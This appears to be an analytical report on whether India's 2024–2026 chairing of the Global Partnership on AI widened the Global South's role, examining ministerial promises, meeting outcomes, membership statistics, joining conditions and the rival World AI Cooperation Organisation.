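The Plenary met in Paris in November 2025 to review the year's projects and discuss the 2026 work plan, according to NICT's *Report on Participation in the 2025 Autumn GPAI Plenary Meeting* (2025). Le Peuch, reporting for the Montreal centre in *CEIMIA in Action* (2026), wrote that the agenda also covered AI agents and computing capacity. Another Plenary is due in December 2026 to discuss projects for 2027. Under the concept note, the last Plenary of the year also chooses the next chairs.

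## Did India's chairing give the Global South a larger place in GPAI?

India gave developing countries' concerns more room on GPAI's agenda, but it did little to bring in more of those countries as members. Since India became lead chair in 2024, no low- or middle-income country has joined GPAI through its own application. There is also no public evidence that India's projects led any member to share computing power or data with another.

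### India's case

India wanted GPAI to admit more developing countries, widen access to computing power and data, and give poorer countries a say in how the world governs AI. Rediff Money reported that when ministers adopted the 2023 Ministerial Declaration, Rajeev Chandrasekhar told reporters it was meant to make AI's benefits available to every country, including those of the Global South. A Research Data Alliance forum post, *Building upon the Global Partnership on AI Ministerial Declaration New Delhi 2023*, argued that AI resources were concentrated in the West and said India hoped to pool expertise and diversify the people who develop AI. The post is a second-hand account, but Indian officials used similar language throughout 2024.

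S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at India's IT ministry, told a roundtable on the Global South at the July summit that GPAI needed to engage more of the region's countries, according to GPAI's official summit report (2024). That December, as India's term was ending, Jitin Prasada told the Belgrade summit that India had brought the Global South's needs to the forefront of global AI discussions, according to IndiaAI's *India's vision for AI* (2024).

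Membership, resources and a voice in GPAI are separate gains, because countries can speak at its meetings without being members, and new members do not necessarily get access to processors.

### What ministers promised in 2023

The 2023 Ministerial Declaration uses the term "low and middle-income countries" and does not contain the phrase "Global South". It is easier to check which countries the declaration's term covers because the World Bank publishes a list of them every year.

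In paragraph 14 of GPAI's declaration, ministers reaffirmed their commitment to a diverse membership, "with a particular focus on low and middle-income countries". They set no numerical target or deadline. The commitment already existed, so India cannot claim it as new.

In paragraph 7, ministers supported India's "intention" to promote "collaborative AI for global partnership among GPAI Members" through projects that would widen access to computing, datasets, algorithms, software and testbeds. This did not oblige any government to provide these resources. The projects were also intended for GPAI's own members, and three quarters of the member countries were high-income. Researchers in non-members such as Kenya or Bangladesh would have gained nothing unless members chose to extend the projects to them.

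In paragraph 8, ministers backed the development of AI skills, infrastructure and policies beyond GPAI's membership, "including among low and middle-income countries", but did not say who would pay.

The most concrete result for India was in paragraph 9, where ministers made sustainable agriculture a new thematic priority for GPAI. IndiaAI's *India presidency puts agriculture on top for AI-led transformation* (2023) reports that Inma Martinez, the experts' chair, credited India's presidency with putting farming at the top of its aims for AI. Martinez also led GPAI's project on AI in farming, so she had a reason to welcome the change.

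### What the meetings produced

India began with farming. Its Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology consulted Indian specialists online on 26 March 2024 and held an international session on 3 April. The international session drew 95 people from 24 countries, according to the ministry's *Report on GPAI Sustainable Agriculture Convening* (2025). Officials from the United States, Brazil, Senegal and other member countries took part, as did speakers from Kenya, Malaysia and Azerbaijan, which were not members.

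The participants compared working projects. One in Colombia used satellite images to advise farmers and had reportedly cut fertiliser use by 30 percent. Another, in Kenya, used data in local languages on crop yields, farm boundaries and weather. Speakers also described obstacles, such as small farmers having no incentive to share their data.

A key objective was to assemble a repository of AI solutions to which partners around the world could contribute, the kind of shared resource India had promised. Under "Outcomes", the ministry listed the organisations present and the number of attendees, countries and breakout rooms, but did not list a repository.

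The closest examples of sharing came up at the July summit's farming session. A manager at the Indian non-profit Wadhwani AI said it had open-sourced its models for managing cotton pests. The Indian company Cropin had done the same with a language model for crop advice. Developers elsewhere can reuse both, but GPAI had no evident part in either release.

The health meeting on 3 July had a similar result. Panellists warned that models built in rich countries might work poorly in places with different diseases and health systems, according to the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology. They also said that some low- and middle-income countries have surprisingly good digital networks. Participants recommended building health datasets, open-source models and an "AI playbook" for healthcare. The ministry recorded no budget, deadline or responsible body for any of these, and most of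 the speakers worked in India.

#### "Collaborative AI"

That evening's session, "Collaborative AI on Global Partnership", was the main test of India's promise on resources. IndiaAI said in the agenda that participants would identify "institutional mechanisms" for widening access to AI resources through GPAI.

The discussion stayed general. Anirudh Suri, an Indian technology investor, argued that developing countries would need to be competitive in AI before they could have a say in its governance. He wanted companies with computing resources to open them to researchers and startups in the Global South. Mathieu Marcotte of CEIMIA, the Montreal centre, proposed starting with very small projects that could grow. Rudra Chaudhuri of Carnegie India, a think tank, recalled a Nigerian diplomat who wanted to know what practical use AI would be to Nigeria.

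The ministry's summary mentions no agreed mechanism and no offer of computing time or data. But it is a poor record, because its list of topics, which includes India's PARAM supercomputers, repeats almost word for word the list for a different session on Indian infrastructure. The ministry may have left out an offer, but nothing published since suggests that anyone made one.

#### The Global South roundtable

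Representatives of Brazil, Cuba, Malaysia, Morocco, Namibia, Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa and Sri Lanka joined Indian officials at the roundtable on 4 July. Of these nine countries, only Brazil and Senegal belonged to GPAI. India therefore gave non-members a chance to speak, although several of the speakers were diplomats already posted in New Delhi.

The roundtable's agenda included "the possibility of creating a new multilateral organisation" to give the Global South a voice. This was odd, because ministers had announced a renewed GPAI that was supposed to welcome developing countries just one day earlier. The item suggests that India's officials doubted whether GPAI would be enough.

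The guests disagreed about whether the Global South needed its own AI organisation. Namibia's high commissioner wanted a new one for the Global South, while Morocco preferred a global one that would not focus solely on developing countries. South Africa's representative complained that most AI forums were in the Global North and urged developing countries to unite. The ministry reported afterwards that the countries had "acknowledged and appreciated" India's role, but guests usually praise their host. None of the seven non-members present has since joined GPAI.

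### Did members share anything later?

Part of India's programme seems to have lasted. India hosted the GPAI Council's meeting of 20 February 2026 alongside its AI Impact Summit. In their summary for GPAI, the co-chairs listed the impact of AI on agriculture among members' priorities, two years after India had introduced the subject.

The co-chairs' only mention of computing was of new live data on AI computing capacity. A government can use such data to see how far behind it is, but the data does not provide processors. The co-chairs also wanted to add open-source tools to an OECD catalogue that anyone can use.

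In the week before the Council met, Sharma and Munga (2026) wrote in *South-South AI Collaboration* that computing infrastructure and good datasets were still scarce and costly for governments across the Global South.

### Counting the members

Membership is easier to measure, but the result depends on how one defines the Global South. The table uses three common definitions and includes the EU's member states for comparison, but not the EU itself.

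| Member countries | Before the merger (28) | July 2024 (44) | February 2026 (46) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the OECD | 6 (21%) | 6 (14%) | 8 (17%) |
| Low- or middle-income, by World Bank lists | 7 (25%) | 9 (20%) | 8 (17%) |
| In the Group of 77 | 5 (18%) | 8 (18%) | 9 (20%) |
| In the EU | 12 (43%) | 22 (50%) | 23 (50%) |

The merger added 16 countries, all of them OECD members, so the share of members from outside the OECD fell by about a third. It partly recovered in February 2026, when Malta and Saudi Arabia joined.

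Counting members by income gives a different result because some OECD members are not rich. Mexico and Türkiye were already in GPAI, and the merger added Colombia and Costa Rica, raising the number of low- and middle-income members from seven to nine. Their share fell, however, because most of the new members were wealthy. In July 2025, the World Bank moved Costa Rica into its high-income group, which reduced the number to eight.

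The Group of 77 is a coalition of developing countries at the UN, but members can stay after becoming rich. Singapore, Chile and Saudi Arabia belong to it, while Mexico, Türkiye and Serbia do not. Group of 77 membership is the only one of the three measures by which the Global South's share has grown, and the growth since the merger comes entirely from Saudi Arabia.

Argentina, Brazil, India and Senegal are the only GPAI members that pass all three tests, and all four joined before India became lead chair. GPAI still has no member from the World Bank's low-income group, and Senegal is its only member in Africa.

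The Indian government presented the merger as an achievement of its leadership, so an assessment of its chairing should include the merger's effect on GPAI's membership, even though India did not choose the OECD's members.

### The forecast of 65 members

Indian press coverage had raised much higher expectations. On 3 July 2024, the Indian news outlet Firstpost reported that several governments supported India's plan to turn GPAI into "the global AI regulator". It wrote that the partnership would grow to nearly 44 countries by early 2025 and planned to reach 65 by February. The two dates are nearly the same, which suggests that the reporter or a source had confused the plan's details.

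The merger brought GPAI to 44 countries that same day. Reaching the forecast of 65 would have required another 21 in about seven months, but none joined in that time. Only two have joined since, and the OECD's current membership list, in *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*, has 46 countries.

The description of GPAI as a regulator was wrong too, because GPAI cannot impose rules. Firstpost attributed the claim that governments supported the plan to unnamed "government insiders", so the story is better evidence of what some Indian officials hoped for than of what other members had accepted.

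Firstpost also wrote that expansion would address the dominance of EU countries in GPAI. The merger instead increased their share of the membership from 12 of 28 countries to 22 of 44, and it stayed at half when Malta joined.

### How hard is it to join?

The OECD said in July 2024 that the integrated partnership aimed to welcome developing and emerging economies. A country that wants to join must meet three conditions and pay the annual fee of EUR 20,000:

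- adhere to the OECD Recommendation on AI;
- show that it plays an active part in promoting responsible AI, "grounded in human rights", at home and abroad; and
- show that it can nominate experts who know enough about AI to contribute.

The applicant first writes to the secretariat, which makes a preliminary check and may invite the applicant to complete a form. All existing members see the form, and the applicant may be able to attend GPAI meetings while they consider it.

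The fee is small for almost any government. The requirement to adhere to the OECD's principles should not stop many countries either, since more than 50 had agreed to them by 2024, according to Brookings. Some governments may still dislike having to accept a text written by an organization of mostly rich countries.

The other two conditions favour countries that already have AI policies and specialists. Saudi Arabia, for example, had submitted more than 60 policies to the OECD's AI observatory, the third-highest number in the world, according to Zawya's *Saudi Arabia becomes first Arab nation to join global AI partnership* (2026). A poor country with a handful of officials working on technology would find it much harder to build such a record, and might want to join GPAI because it lacks one.

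Members seem to apply the human rights condition flexibly, since they admitted Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy with a widely criticised record. The condition could still keep out another applicant, because a single member can block an application.

It is unclear whether developing countries have applied and failed or have not applied. The published record covers successful applications, such as Malta's, which its Ministry for the Economy, Enterprise and Strategic Projects announced in *Malta joins the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026). If few developing countries have applied, the conditions for membership may matter less than doubts about what membership would bring.

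In their 2026 summary, the co-chairs also described members' aims for expansion differently. They wrote of growing "on the basis of shared values" and of a diversity of national and regional perspectives, but did not repeat the 2023 focus on low- and middle-income countries. The summary was not a negotiated declaration, so the omission may not reflect a decision.

### What can a small group of members do?

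India's supporters can reply, with good reason, that each member's vote counts for more under consensus, even though the percentages fell. Under the old two-thirds rule, opponents needed ten votes to block a proposal if every member voted, and the low- and middle-income countries had seven. Now a single member can block a proposal. Membership has also become cheaper for countries outside the OECD.

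A veto, which rich members also have, can block things such as a work programme that ignores developing countries, but it cannot make Japan or the United States share computing power, which India's resource agenda required.

Countries can also benefit from GPAI's work without joining. In February 2026, the Council backed an AI Policy Toolkit that members are developing with countries and organisations outside GPAI. The toolkit helps governments review their AI policies, choose priorities and find examples from elsewhere. *From dialogue to delivery* (Russo, O'Connor and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops on the toolkit that the OECD held in Bangkok in 2025 and 2026. Southeast Asian participants wanted help deciding what to do first and coordinating ministries, and asked how to adapt the toolkit to different countries.

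The toolkit involves real cooperation with developing countries, and it may reach more of them than membership would. But Japan and the United Kingdom supported the OECD's work in the region. The toolkit also offers policy advice, whereas India had promised access to computing and data. Countries outside GPAI can help shape the toolkit but have no vote on the work programme it belongs to.

### Is the merged body diverse enough?

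In September 2024, Brookings took the view that India's chairing had given the Global South a larger place in GPAI. It considered the merged body diverse enough to avoid criticism that it wasn't inclusive, yet "small enough to be agile and get things done". It also argued that inclusiveness should not be a new institution's only aim, and that a body could become more inclusive over time, as GPAI had.

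Andrew Wyckoff, who wrote the commentary, had directed the OECD's work on science, technology and innovation until July 2023, according to his OECD profile. He knew the subject well but was judging a merger with his former employer. He also looked at it from the OECD's side, writing that it added six countries to the OECD's AI work. It did make that work more diverse, since the 38 OECD members gained six partners from outside. But it also brought 16 more OECD countries into GPAI, which left countries outside the OECD with a smaller share of the membership.

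The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI published a much less comfortable figure that month. In *Governing AI for Humanity*, it examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, including GPAI and the OECD's principles. Seven countries were party to all of them, while 118, mostly in the Global South, were party to none. (At India's roundtable in July, the Indian diplomat Mahaveer Singhvi had said that more than 119 countries had not taken part in "any" global discussion on AI. That was an exaggeration, because UNESCO's members had adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021.)

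GPAI's growth has not reduced the UN body's figure, because every country that has joined since India became lead chair was already party to at least one of the seven initiatives. The 16 countries that came in with the merger were already party to the OECD's principles. Saudi Arabia belongs to the G20 and Malta to the Council of Europe, and both groups' AI initiatives were also among the seven.

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up another international AI body, the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China initiated and will host. The signatories included ten African countries and two GPAI members, Brazil and Serbia, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Cuba, which had attended India's roundtable, also signed.

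By November, the new organisation had 38 founding members, according to China's foreign ministry. It promised practical cooperation and training for the Global South, 曹 and 孙 (2026) report for the state news agency Xinhua in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*. China had only just become the first country to ratify the agreement, so the organisation has yet to show that it can deliver either. But it attracted ten African governments on its first day, compared with one for GPAI in six years.
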